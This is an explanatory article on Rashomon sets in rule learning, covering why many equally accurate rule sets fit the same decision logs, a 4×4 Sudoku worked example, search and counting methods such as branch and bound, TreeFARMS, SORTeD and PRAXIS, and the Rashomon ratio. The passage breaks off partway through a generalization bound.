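# Many equally accurate rule sets and the problem of identifying a system's real constraints

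## What does it mean for many rule sets to fit equally well?

Rule learning is a branch of machine learning and statistics in which a program takes examples of decisions and returns a short list of if-then statements that reproduces them. The decisions may come from a person, software or an institution, and might include which payments a bank's compliance desk let through, which posts a moderator removed or which rosters a hospital accepted. Such lists are appealing because people can read them. Someone who knows the bank can check four rules in a minute and say which one looks wrong.

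A set of examples seldom singles out one list of rules. Many lists, some with hardly a condition in common, can reproduce the same record equally well, and at most some of them state what the decision-maker had in mind. This is an old worry in statistics. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) states that when many different models are equally good, a modeller cannot determine which of them generated the data. For rules, the question is what would justify calling one of these lists the constraint that the decision-maker meant to obey or impose. The answer depends a good deal on what "fit" and "equally" mean, so the definitions come first.

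### Rules, constraints and demonstrations

A rule is a single if-then statement, such as "if the payment exceeds $10,000 and the account is less than 30 days old, flag the payment". A rule set is an unordered collection of rules, and it flags a case if any of its rules applies. For example, a set of two rules could contain the rule above and "if the recipient is on a sanctions list, flag the payment". *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis, 2024) gives all the rules in a set the same output, so they can never contradict each other.

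In a rule list, order matters because the first rule that applies decides. An example is "if the customer is a government agency, pass; otherwise, if the payment exceeds $10,000, flag; otherwise pass". If the first two rules are swapped, an agency's $50,000 payment is flagged instead of passed. A decision tree asks one question at a time, and the next question can depend on the last answer. For example, it might first ask whether the payment is above $10,000, then ask whether the account is new if it is, or whether the recipient is abroad if it isn't. The three forms overlap. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) treats a rule list as a decision tree in which at least one answer to every question leads directly to a decision. Any tree that answers "flag" or "pass" can also be converted into a rule set by turning each path that ends in "flag" into a rule that joins the path's answers with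 "and".

A constraint is a condition that permitted behaviour must satisfy, such as "no payment above $10,000 leaves an account less than 30 days old". A rule that flags violations has the same content. The intended constraint is the one the compliance desk meant to enforce, regardless of what an outsider infers from its logs. A demonstration is a recorded example of behaviour that satisfies the constraint, such as a log entry for a $4,000 payment that went through. Logs of this kind usually contain no labelled examples of violations, which is one of the most important limitations of the data.

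### The Rashomon set

The standard definition of "equally good" allows a little slack. In the notation of Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, lightly shortened, the Rashomon set is

R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

Here F is the model class, the set of all models under consideration (say, all rule sets with at most five rules from a fixed menu), and f is any model in F. The loss L(f) measures how badly f fits the available data; the simplest loss is the share of cases that f gets wrong. L* is the lowest loss of any model in F. The tolerance ε is how far a model's loss can exceed L* while the model still counts as equally good. If the best rule set gets 30% of cases wrong and ε is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every rule set with an error of 31% or less.

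In the essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, the statistician Breiman (2001) took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950), in which four witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and generally many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman gave three such equations as examples. Two share a single variable and the third shares none with either, so an analyst who asked which variables matter would reach a different conclusion from each. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data from different random starting points, and the runs ended in 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

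Whether a model belongs to the Rashomon set depends on its score on particular data, the models it is compared with, and the cut-off somebody chose. The definition doesn't require the model to be true. Two members can also disagree on the recorded cases. For example, two rule sets can each get 30% of the cases wrong, but for different people.

Papers also define the cut-off differently. Parikh adds ε to the best loss, L*. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) instead sets the limit at L* × (1 + ε), so with a best loss of 0.30 and ε of 0.01, the limit is 0.303 rather than 0.31. Ciaperoni and colleagues set an absolute ceiling on the loss without reference to the best model, which can admit rule sets with quite different accuracy. In their plot of one Rashomon set for COMPAS, a widely used dataset on reoffending, accuracy ranges from 0.56 to 0.65, a wide range for rule sets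 treated as equally good. Two rule sets in the plot have similar accuracy but differ sharply in how evenly their predictions fall across racial groups.

### A worked example: 4×4 Sudoku

A 4×4 Sudoku grid holds the numbers 1 to 4 so that each row, each column and each 2×2 corner block contains every number once. *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues, 2025) uses this puzzle to show how a program that learns constraints from examples can go wrong. The program sees only two correctly solved grids. Both happen to have four different numbers on the main diagonal (top left to bottom right), so the program may add a diagonal rule that Sudoku does not have.

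These two grids will do. Akman (2008), in *Partial Chromatic Polynomials and Diagonally Distinct Sudoku Squares*, prints the left one.

```
1 2 3 4      1 2 4 3
3 4 1 2      3 4 2 1
4 3 2 1      2 1 3 4
2 1 4 3      4 3 1 2
```

There are few enough valid grids to count by hand. The top-left block can be filled in 24 ways. TIFR's *Shi Doku* explains that each of these leaves four arrangements for the top-right block and four for the bottom-left, which makes 16 combinations. Each combination allows at most one way to fill the bottom-right block. Four of the 16 lead to a contradiction, so 12 remain, giving 24 × 12 = 288 valid grids. A puzzle column, Prospect's *Enigmas & puzzles* (2005), reaches the same total by fixing the first row and counting what can follow it.

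These are the twelve grids whose top-left block is 1 2 over 3 4, along with their diagonals. The anti-diagonal runs from top right to bottom left.

| Grid, row by row | Main diagonal | Anti-diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| 1234 / 3412 / 2143 / 4321 | 1 4 4 1 | 4 1 1 4 |
| 1234 / 3412 / 2341 / 4123 | 1 4 4 3 | 4 1 3 4 |
| 1234 / 3412 / 4123 / 2341 | 1 4 2 1 | 4 1 1 2 |
| 1234 / 3412 / 4321 / 2143 | 1 4 2 3 (all different) | 4 1 3 2 (all different) |
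| 1234 / 3421 / 2143 / 4312 | 1 4 4 2 | 4 2 1 4 |
| 1234 / 3421 / 4312 / 2143 | 1 4 1 3 | 4 2 3 2 |
| 1243 / 3412 / 2134 / 4321 | 1 4 3 1 | 3 1 1 4 |
| 1243 / 3412 / 4321 / 2134 | 1 4 2 4 | 3 1 3 2 |
| 1243 / 3421 / 2134 / 4312 | 1 4 3 2 (all different) | 3 2 1 4 (all different) |
| 1243 / 3421 / 2314 / 4132 | 1 4 1 2 | 3 2 3 4 |
| 1243 / 3421 / 4132 / 2314 | 1 4 3 4 | 3 2 1 2 |
| 1243 / 3421 / 4312 / 2134 | 1 4 1 4 | 3 2 3 2 |

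Two of the twelve have four different numbers on the main diagonal. Renaming the numbers cannot create or remove a repeat, so 2 × 24 = 48 of the 288 grids satisfy this diagonal rule. The same two are also the only ones with four different numbers on the anti-diagonal. So in ordinary 4×4 Sudoku, a grid satisfies one diagonal rule exactly when it satisfies the other, which most people would not guess from the rules.

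The rule "rows" forbids any grid in which two cells in the same row hold the same number, and the rules for columns, blocks, the main diagonal and the anti-diagonal work the same way. A learner may switch each of the five rules on or off, so F contains 32 rule sets. The loss is the share of the demonstrations that a rule set forbids. Both example grids satisfy all five rules, so all 32 rule sets have a loss of zero. L* is therefore zero, and the Rashomon set is all of F, including the rule set with no rules, even at ε = 0.

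| Rules in force | Grids permitted |
|---|---|
| none | 4,294,967,296 |
| rows, blocks | 9,216 |
| rows, columns | 576 |
| rows, columns, blocks | 288 |
| rows, columns, blocks, main diagonal | 48 |
| rows, columns, blocks, anti-diagonal | 48 |
| rows, columns, main diagonal | 48 |

Demonstrations can show that a rule set is wrong only if it forbids something the demonstrator did. The empty rule set forbids nothing, so demonstrations can't rule it out. They also can't rule out other rule sets that permit too much, because nobody recorded a violation.

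Changing any of the three ingredients changes the answer. If the model class has no diagonal rules, F shrinks to eight rule sets, none of which contains the spurious diagonal rule. If the model class also includes rules about single cells, as in the system of Balafas and colleagues, then "the top-left cell holds a 1" becomes a candidate because it is true of both examples. Together with the ordinary rules, it permits 72 grids. A rich enough model class would also contain the rule "the grid is one of these two examples".

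The choice of loss matters as much. Ciaperoni and colleagues, like most people who work on readable models, add a penalty for length, so the loss is the error plus λ times the number of rules, where λ is a small positive number. This penalty discourages needless rules on labelled data, but on the two Sudoku grids it gives the empty rule set the lowest loss of all, because its error is already zero and any rule would add λ to the loss.

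Which other rule sets are admitted then depends on the tolerance. With λ at 0.01, a tolerance of 0.02 admits the 16 rule sets that have at most two rules, which excludes the true rules of Sudoku. A tolerance of 0.03 admits 26, including rows, columns and blocks, and 0.04 admits 31, including the spurious diagonal version again. Under the multiplying convention, every value of ε would admit only the empty rule set, because its loss is zero and any multiple of zero is zero. Readers therefore learn very little from a report of "the rule sets that fit these data" unless the analyst also gives the class, the loss and the tolerance.

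### Rivals that disagree about cases nobody has seen

"Rows, columns, blocks" and "rows, columns, blocks, main diagonal" both fit the two examples perfectly, but only the first allows 240 of the 288 valid grids. The first grid in the list of twelve is one of the 240, with 1 4 4 1 on its main diagonal. Anyone who knows the rules can settle which rule set is correct by saying whether that grid is allowed. Balafas and colleagues call this question a membership query, and their system uses it to remove spurious constraints. Another solved grid could also rule out the diagonal rule if it repeated a number on the diagonal. But solved grids could never prove the diagonal rule, because every grid permitted by the stricter rule set is also permitted by the looser one. If the rule were real, more solved grids would only make a coincidence harder to believe (two random draws from the 288 both have four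 different numbers on the main diagonal one time in 36).

### Rivals that permit exactly the same cases

By contrast, the rule sets "rows, columns, blocks, main diagonal" and "rows, columns, blocks, anti-diagonal" permit the same 48 grids and forbid all others. Membership queries cannot distinguish them, because every query gets the same answer under both.

McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, define two decision trees T₁ and T₂ as equivalent if T₁(x) = T₂(x) for every possible case x. This definition does not depend on a dataset. More data can show that two models with equal accuracy on one dataset differ in accuracy, but no further data of the same kind can distinguish equivalent trees, because they agree on every possible case, seen or unseen. Balafas and colleagues apply the same idea to constraints, counting a learned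 set as correct when it permits exactly the solutions that the target set permits.

Equivalent wordings are common even in this small example. If the main diagonal is 1, 2, 3, 4, there are only two ways to complete the grid without repeating a number in any row or column. Both have correct blocks, so the block rule adds nothing once the rules for rows, columns and one diagonal apply. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *Number of diagonal Latin squares of order n* gives the same count of 48 for 4×4 squares with no repeats in any row, column or diagonal, again without a block rule. Six of the 32 rule sets describe these 48 grids: rows and columns with one diagonal or both, each with or without the block rule. Each of the other 26 allows a different set of grids, so the 32 wordings express 27 distinct constraints.

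The inflation can be far worse in real datasets. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, took lists of every near-optimal tree for several datasets, which a search algorithm can produce for small trees, and removed the equivalent ones. Their COMPAS data record whether each of 6,907 people released from prison was arrested within two years. The Rashomon set held about 12,785 trees, but only about 2,135 differed in their predictions. For a dataset on whether people would accept a coupon, 666 trees came down to 55. A raw count of models therefore overstates how many real alternatives there are. Many still remain, since the 2,135 COMPAS trees disagree about somebody and are each within the tolerance of the best.

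### Rivals that come apart when the surroundings change

Equivalence between whole rule sets does not carry over to the individual rules in them. The two diagonal rules match only in the company of other rules, and it matters which ones. Dropping the block rule makes no difference: rows and columns with either diagonal still give the same 48 grids. Dropping the column rule does separate them. Rows and blocks alone permit 9,216 grids, because each pair of rows can be filled in 96 ways and 96 × 96 = 9,216. Adding the main diagonal cuts that to 1,536 grids, and adding the anti-diagonal instead also leaves 1,536, but only 288 grids are on both lists. This one satisfies the main-diagonal version and fails the other, with 4 1 4 1 on its anti-diagonal:

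```
1 2 3 4
3 4 1 2
3 4 2 1
1 2 4 3
```

Omitting the block rule can cause a similar problem. "Rows, columns, main diagonal" and "rows, columns, blocks, main diagonal" are equivalent while the diagonal rule applies. Without it, the first permits 576 grids (the figure in OEIS's *Number of Latin squares of order n; or labeled quasigroups*) and the second permits 288. A learner who had chosen the shorter set as a harmless simplification would then be wrong about half the grids it permits.

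The problem also arises in decision trees, as McTavish, Boner and colleagues illustrate with two trees that both return yes only when conditions A and B hold. One tree tests A first and the other tests B first. They always agree on complete records. But if a record lacks the value of A and shows that B is false, the tree that starts with B correctly returns no, while the tree that starts with A cannot get past its first test. A looser version of this occurs in larger models. Parikh cites experiments in which neural networks with similar scores on held-out data behaved very differently on inputs from a new source.

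The word "intended" covers two different demands. Suppose one puzzle-setter means the main diagonal and another means the anti-diagonal. As long as the ordinary rules stay in force, both setters accept and reject exactly the same grids. Someone who only needs to know which grids will pass has nothing left to find out, and the standard of equal solutions that Balafas and colleagues use is the right one. That standard is not enough for someone who plans to relax the column rule or wants to know what the setter was thinking. Anyone who claims to have found the real constraint has to specify which cases the claim covers and which changes it should survive, and the more cases and changes they include, the more evidence they need.

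## How are all the good rule sets found and counted?

The Sudoku learner had 32 rule sets to choose from, few enough to check by hand. Each new candidate rule doubles that number, because a set can include the rule or leave it out. With 50 candidate rules, there are 2⁵⁰ rule sets, about 1.1 quadrillion.

The number of possible decision trees grows even faster. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no features, no path uses the same feature twice, and the depth limit is 4, meaning that no path has more than four questions. After three questions, 17 features are unused, so there are 18 options: ask about one of them or stop. One level up, there are 18 features and two smaller trees below each question, which gives 1 + 18 × 18² = 5,833 options. The next level has 1 + 19 × 5,833², or about 646 million, and the top has 1 + 20 × (646 million)², or about 8.4 × 10¹⁸. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* gives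 the same figure for trees of depth 4. This count excludes the choice of answers at the ends of the paths, which would multiply the total again.

Ciaperoni and colleagues note that listing every good rule set is #P-hard. The class #P consists of problems that involve counting solutions, such as the number of ways to make a logical formula true. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as any of these, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case. The list can also be too long to print in a reasonable time. Practical methods therefore rely on ruling out large parts of the search early, which is possible on most real data.

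### Branch and bound for rule sets

The method of Ciaperoni and colleagues needs records of both kinds, cases that the decision-maker flagged and cases that passed. It scores a rule set S by its error plus the penalty for length described earlier:

f(S) = error + λ|S|

Here |S| is the number of rules, and a rule set counts as good if f(S) is at most θ, a threshold the analyst picks.

The program numbers the candidate rules and starts from the empty set. It extends a set one rule at a time, adding only rules numbered higher than those already in the set. It can reach {2, 3} from {2} but not from {3}, so no rule set comes up twice. The rule sets form a tree, with each set's extensions on the branches below it.

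The saving comes from a lower bound, a number that no extension of S can beat:

b(S) = false positives + λ|S|

False positives are passed cases that S flags, as a share of all records. Adding a rule never unflags a case, so this share cannot fall, and the penalty rises with every rule. The bound b(S) leaves out false negatives (flagged cases that S misses) because a later rule might catch them. If b(S) is above θ, S and every rule set below it on the branch must also score above θ, so the program can drop the whole branch without searching it.

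Take ten payments, A to J. The compliance desk flagged A, B, C and D and passed the other six. There are three candidate rules:

1. The payment exceeds $10,000 (true of D, E, F and G).
2. The account is less than 30 days old (true of A, B and C).
3. The recipient is abroad (true of C and D).

Let λ be 0.1 and θ be 0.3, so that each mistake and each rule costs 0.1.

| Rule set | False positives | False negatives | b(S) | f(S) | Result |
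|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | not good, but worth extending |
| {1} | 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | branch dropped |
| {2} | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | good |
| {3} | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | good |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | good |

Rule 1 flags three payments that the desk passed, and adding more rules cannot unflag them. The program therefore never scores {1, 2}, {1, 3} or {1, 2, 3}. This saves little work with three rules, but with 50, dropping {1} would remove half of all the rule sets.

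Two refinements cut the search further. Suppose rule 1 had flagged only two passed payments, E and F. Then b({1}) would be 0.3, which is not above the ceiling, so the basic test would keep the branch open. But adding any other rule raises b by at least 0.1, which would put it above the ceiling, so the look-ahead bound lets the program stop there. The size bound applies the same reasoning to several rules. At most (θ − b(S))/λ more rules, rounded down, can be added to S without exceeding the ceiling.

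The published formula for the size bound mistakenly compares that number with the number of rules in S, which b(S) already accounts for. In the example, the formula would reject {2, 3}, which ties for the best score. The program's counts matched those of a general-purpose solver on all four test problems, so the code is probably correct.

In one test on credit applications, 30 candidate rules gave about a billion possible rule sets, of which 2,807 were good. The program listed the good ones in 0.07 seconds, while the general-purpose solver took 19 seconds and a search without any pruning took more than eight hours. When Ciaperoni and colleagues switched off the bounds one at a time on the COMPAS reoffending data, removing the look-ahead bound nearly doubled the running time, while removing the basic bound added only 7%.

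The search is easier when the log contains only demonstrations, meaning permitted cases. There are then no false negatives, so b(S) equals f(S) and the program never explores a branch that yields no good rule set. But the result is less useful, because the list fills up with short, permissive rule sets, including the empty one, as it did with the Sudoku grids.

### What goes into the search

The list of good rule sets is complete only for the candidate rules given to the search. Ciaperoni and colleagues tested their methods on four datasets: COMPAS, credit applications, votes by members of the US Congress, and edible and poisonous mushrooms. A standard program first collected combinations of conditions that occur often in the data, and in the main experiments the search used the 50 that covered the most records. This is a sensible way to save time, but it can exclude real constraints, because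 many important rules cover very few cases. A bank's rule about recipients on a sanctions list, for example, might apply to one payment in 100,000. It would not be among the candidates, so even a complete list of good rule sets would not contain it.

The ceiling matters just as much. Ciaperoni and colleagues handled Rashomon sets with up to 10⁸ members, but some of their ceilings were very generous. On COMPAS, with λ at 0.1, they raised the ceiling θ as high as 1.1, which admits a set of five rules with an error of 60%. Tossing a coin would give an error of 50%, and flagging nobody, which needs no rules, gives about 45% on these data. There are about 2.4 million ways to pick at most five rules from 50, and most of them presumably qualify.

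The weakest rule sets in the COMPAS plot have an accuracy of 0.56, which barely improves on having no rules, so calling them "equally accurate" is a stretch. The algorithm works correctly with any ceiling, but a count of 10⁸ obtained with a loose one is little help in estimating how many serious rivals there are.

### Counting and sampling without a full list

When there are too many good rule sets to list, Ciaperoni and colleagues count them and draw a fair sample using random parity constraints, a technique from research on logical formulas.

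The method divides the collection into random portions of similar size, counts one portion and multiplies. To make a cut, it flips a coin for each candidate rule to decide whether the rule joins a group, then flips once more to decide whether a rule set must contain an odd or an even number of rules from that group. On average, half of all rule sets meet this condition. Ten such conditions leave about one in 1,024, so if 30 good rule sets meet all ten, there are roughly 30,000 in all.

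The payments example has three good sets: {2}, {3} and {2, 3}. Suppose the random group consists of rules 2 and 3. Requiring an odd number of rules from the group leaves {2} and {3}, and doubling gives an estimate of 4. Requiring an even number leaves only {2, 3}, for an estimate of 2. Both estimates are off by one, so the program repeats the procedure with new coin flips and takes the median. To sample a good set, it picks a random portion of manageable size and then a random set from that portion.

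The demands also speed up the search inside a portion. If a good set must contain exactly one of rules 2 and 3, choosing whether to include rule 3 also determines whether to include rule 2, so the program has one fewer decision to explore.

In theory, the user can choose how accurate the count should be and how often it may miss that target. Ciaperoni and colleagues asked for a count within a factor of 1.2 but allowed a failure rate of 90%, so the formal guarantee behind their experiments is very weak. Their estimates were much better than the guarantee required. On the credit data, the method returned 2,810, and the true count was 2,807.

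They also offer a faster method that builds rule sets in stages and keeps only a random selection of the unfinished ones at each stage. For the voting data, it estimated 289 good rule sets when there were 364. At practical settings, some rule sets can be far more likely than others to be sampled.

A sample is often enough to describe the whole set. For a COMPAS Rashomon set of 1,409 rule sets, samples of 10% gave good estimates of the median and quartiles of four fairness measures. Estimates of the minimum were less stable. Whether any good rule set ignores age is a similar question about an extreme, so a sample that contains no such rule set doesn't show that none exists.

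### From rule lists to trees

Rashomon sets were first listed exactly for models more rigid than rule sets. Ciaperoni and colleagues point out that the structure of rule lists and trees allows extra pruning that rule sets don't permit. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (Mata, Kanamori and Arimura, 2022) builds on CORELS, a program that finds the single best rule list. An earlier method ran CORELS repeatedly, withholding a condition from a list it had already found each time, and had to store every result to avoid repeats. On COMPAS, it found 40 rule lists before reaching the 6,000-second time limit. The new program searched the tree of possible lists once and kept every list within the tolerance. It found 23,354 lists in about 1,000 seconds, with at most three rules each (including the final "otherwise") and a tolerance of 15 percentage points.

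TreeFARMS, also from 2022, did the same for decision trees with few endpoints. Different sequences of questions often lead to the same group of records. The best ways to continue from there are then the same, so the program solves each group once and reuses the answer. It identifies each group by a list of exactly which records belong to it, which takes a great deal of memory. SORTeD instead identifies a group by the questions and answers that led to it. This takes much less memory, but SORTeD doesn't detect when two different routes reach the same records, so it sometimes repeats work.

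Neither approach is always better. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* compares the running times of both with those of PRAXIS, an approximate method that its authors presented at the ICML conference in 2026:

| Dataset | Records | Features | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Taxi | 1,224,158 | 27 | 12.5 seconds | 6 minutes | 1.2 seconds |
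| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | did not finish | 34 hours | 35 seconds |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | did not finish | did not finish | 40 minutes |

"Did not finish" means the program needed more than 90 hours or 200 gigabytes of memory. All runs used trees of depth at most 5 and a tolerance of 3% of the best score.

### How PRAXIS gets its speed

PRAXIS gives each tree a budget, the highest total of mistakes and size penalties that still counts as good. At the top of the tree it tries every first question. Each question splits the records into two groups, and for each group a fast, rough method called the proxy builds one decent tree. If the mistakes and penalties of the two proxy trees add up to more than the budget, PRAXIS discards the question. Otherwise it searches both groups the same way, continuing down the tree.

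Suppose the budget is 100 and a question leads to proxy trees that cost 50 on the left and 45 on the right. The left group's budget is then 55, because a right tree that costs 45 is already known. If the search finds a left tree that costs 48, PRAXIS raises the right group's budget to 52 and searches there again. It repeats this until neither side improves.

The bound b(S) in the rule-set method is a lower bound on the cost of every extension of S, so using it to drop branches never loses a good rule set. A proxy tree's cost is only an upper bound on the lowest possible cost, because a better tree may exist. With proxy costs of 60 on the left and 45 on the right, PRAXIS would discard a question because the total is 105, even if the best left tree cost 52 and the true total of 97 were within the budget. PRAXIS accepts this risk to run faster. Every tree it returns is within the budget, but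 it may miss some that qualify.

The payoff is a limit on the work per result. With the standard proxy, the running time grows at most in proportion to

|R| × n × k³ × d³

where |R| is the number of good trees, n the number of records, k the number of features and d the depth. For each good tree, then, the work grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. TreeFARMS and SORTeD can need exponential time per tree in the worst case. PRAXIS still can't escape the size of the answer: if there are a trillion good trees, it has a trillion trees to represent.

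In practice, PRAXIS finds nearly all the good trees. The paper measures recall, the share of all good trees that PRAXIS finds, on 22 datasets where an exact method could list them all. With the larger of two size penalties, average recall rounded to 1.000 on 20 datasets and was at least 0.994 on the other two. With the smaller penalty, which allows more complex trees, the lowest average was 0.984. This check is impossible on datasets like Higgs, where no exact method finishes, so expecting high recall there means extrapolating from these 22 datasets.

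The few trees that PRAXIS misses may not be a random sample. It is sure to find a tree if, at each of the tree's questions, the proxy could finish all the undecided parts within the budget. It may miss trees whose early questions look unhelpful until several later ones have been asked, because a rough method does badly on these. A constraint with several interacting exceptions could have that form. An analyst can reduce this risk by loosening the budget or using a stronger proxy, but the run will take longer.

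PRAXIS has a stronger guarantee for rule lists. With a few modifications, it returns every good rule list within the depth limit, as long as each step tests a single feature. A rule with two conditions, such as "the payment exceeds $10,000 and the account is new", therefore needs a ready-made feature that combines them.

Rule sets are harder to fit into this framework. Any tree can be rewritten as a rule set, but a short rule set can require a deep tree. For example, a set of three rules, each with two conditions and none shared, needs a tree of depth 6, because in the worst case all six conditions must be checked. The experiments above stopped at depth 5, so even a complete list of trees up to that depth could omit an intended constraint this simple.

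Hospitals and other users of risk scores often want the most urgent cases decided first, so they use rule lists in which the estimated risk falls with each step. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) extends this requirement to trees and computes the Rashomon set of trees that satisfy it. A penalty on branching lets the user move gradually from rule lists to full trees. The search builds combinations of conditions as it goes, so it doesn't need a list of ready-made rules. It does require every endpoint to hold a minimum share of the records, which again excludes rules for rare cases.

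All of these programs search one type of model at a time. *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) searches several types together, using a statistical model to predict which settings of the training procedures will give good results. This produces a sample of the models those procedures generate, not a full list, so it leaves out any model that no setting generates.

### The Rashomon ratio

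A count of good models is hard to interpret without knowing how many models the class contains. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) therefore use the Rashomon ratio, which is the share of all models in the class that belong to the Rashomon set. They argue that a large ratio suggests that a simple, accurate model exists, because a simple model is more likely to be among the good ones if there are many of them.

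Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) write in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that Rashomon ratios are "often large" for data from criminal justice, lending and healthcare. In the 2022 paper, which used trees of depth 7, a tolerance of five percentage points and 38 datasets, even large ratios are only around 10⁻³⁷% or 10⁻³⁸%, and small ones are 10⁻⁴⁰% or less.

The ratios are this small mostly because each arrangement of questions can be paired with so many sets of answers. A full tree of depth 7 has 128 endpoints, each with a yes or no answer, so every arrangement comes in 2¹²⁸ versions. Semenova and colleagues drew random arrangements and gave each endpoint the answer that best fit the training data. Their highest reported ratio, for a credit card dataset, is 2.9387 × 10⁻³⁷%, which is exactly one in 2¹²⁸, as expected if every arrangement they drew was within the tolerance once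 it had the right answers. The ratio for their voting data corresponds to about three arrangements in four. So on these datasets, most arrangements of questions can produce a tree within the tolerance, even though the ratios are tiny. The true ratios are presumably higher still, since changing the answer at an endpoint with very few records would often leave a tree within the tolerance.

Even a tiny share of the possible trees can be an enormous number of trees. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 10¹⁴⁹ ways to arrange the questions in a full tree of depth 7. If every arrangement can reach the tolerance, there are at least that many good trees.

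The ratio is weaker evidence that a simple model exists than the theory might suggest. Semenova and colleagues calculate that if 0.0053% of a complex class is good, and 100,000 simple models are scattered through the class at random, at least one simple model is almost certain to be good. The ratios they measured are about 10³⁴ times smaller than 0.0053%. They acknowledge that real simple models aren't a random draw, and they base their practical case on the finding that five standard learning methods, including the simpler ones, reached similar accuracy where the ratio was large.

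Ratios for different model classes aren't comparable either. The 2,807 good rule sets for the credit data are about 0.0003% of the possible ones, but this doesn't make the credit problem easier than one with a ratio of 10⁻³⁷% for trees. If the analyst added 20 useless rules to the menu and none appeared in any good set, the ratio would fall by a factor of about a million. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* reports that the ratio also drops on 19 datasets as the model class becomes more complex.

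### What a raw count means

A raw count includes rewordings, which made up most of the COMPAS trees described earlier. Rule sets can also be reworded by adding redundant rules. Suppose a good rule set flags every payment from a new account. Adding "the account is new and the recipient is abroad" changes nothing, because the first rule already covers those cases. If the menu contains ten such redundant rules and the ceiling leaves room for two more rules, the same constraint appears 56 times: once alone, 10 times with one extra rule and 45 times with two.

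Near-duplicates inflate the count further. Two rule sets that disagree about only one record in 6,000 count as separate members, and removing exact equivalents leaves both in place. Many more models can add little disagreement about individuals. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a small but varied collection of models came close to the level of disagreement produced by roughly two million TreeFARMS trees.

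This matters when analysts treat the Rashomon set as a kind of vote. Ciaperoni and colleagues suggest that, other things being equal, a feature is more important if it appears in more of the good rule sets. But a feature can appear often because the menu offers many redundant rules that mention it. Fair sampling doesn't help, since it gives every wording the same chance and so favours constraints with many wordings. If 90% of the good rule sets mention account age, that doesn't mean the compliance desk probably had it in mind. A statement about all the good rule sets is more reliable. If every rule set on a complete list of them mentions account age, no rule set from that menu can fit the data as well without it, however many times each constraint was counted.

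## Why do so many rule sets fit, and how far do they disagree?

Parikh divides the causes of a long list of good rule sets into three types. The cause is statistical if the log is too short or has too many errors, structural if the log lacks the information needed to tell the rule sets apart, and procedural if the list results from how the analyst set up the search. The distinction matters because collecting more of the same records can fix a short log but can't supply information that those records never contain.

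### Short logs, missing information and modelling choices

Suppose a compliance desk flags every payment above $10,000, and a rival rule puts the limit at $12,000. If 2% of payments fall between the two limits, a log of 50 payments has a 36% chance of containing none of them, in which case both rules fit the log perfectly. With 500 payments, the chance falls to about 1 in 24,000. The cause here is statistical, because both rules fit only when the log is missing the payments that would separate them. Parikh writes that such multiplicity vanishes with infinite data.

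That is only true if the tolerance shrinks too. With a fixed tolerance of three percentage points, the $12,000 rule stays in the Rashomon set however much data is collected, because it gets only 2% of payments wrong. The data would eventually show that it is worse than the true rule, but it would still count as equally good under the definition.

The cause can be structural. Suppose customers opened every new account in the log online. The rules "the account is new" and "the customer opened the account online" might then flag the same payments. A million more such payments would not separate the two rules, but one payment from a new account opened at a branch could. An unrecorded variable can have a similar effect. If clerks flag recipients whose names they recognise from police notices, and the log doesn't mention the notices, several rules about countries or times of day may fit equally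 well as stand-ins. The lack of recorded violations, as in the Sudoku example, is also a structural cause.

Procedural causes come from the analyst's choices. Suppose the desk applies three rules, each catching ten payments that the others miss. An analyst who has only these rules on the menu and allows at most two gets three equally good pairs, each missing ten payments. Allowing a third rule leaves one perfect rule set. Here the two-rule limit created the rival rule sets, but restrictions can also remove rivals, as leaving the diagonal rules off the Sudoku menu did. Parikh's explanation is that excluding the true rule set tends to leave many similar approximations, while excluding only poor alternatives reduces the number of equally good rule sets.

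The choice of search program also matters, since many programs examine only some of the candidates and a random seed can determine which rule set they return. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, reviewed 80 papers and found that most formal work fixes the model class or the processed dataset in advance, which hides the disagreement that comes from those choices.

### From noisy outcomes to simpler models

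Some outcomes are hard to predict from any record. Whether someone reoffends after leaving prison depends partly on later events, such as finding a job. Semenova and colleagues argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that this noise leads to larger Rashomon ratios through four steps:

1. Noise increases the variance of a model's loss.
2. Higher variance widens the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data.
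3. Analysts notice the gap and switch to simpler models.
4. Good models make up a larger share of a simpler class.

If a model gets a share p of cases wrong, its loss has variance p(1 − p). Noise that flips each label with probability ρ changes the error to p(1 − 2ρ) + ρ. With p at 0.1 and ρ at 0.2, the error rises from 10% to 26% and the variance from 0.09 to 0.19.

The link from variance to the gap rests on an upper limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of every good model exceeds its training error by no more than

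(2/3n) × log(|R|/δ) + √( (2σ²/n) × log(|R|/δ) )

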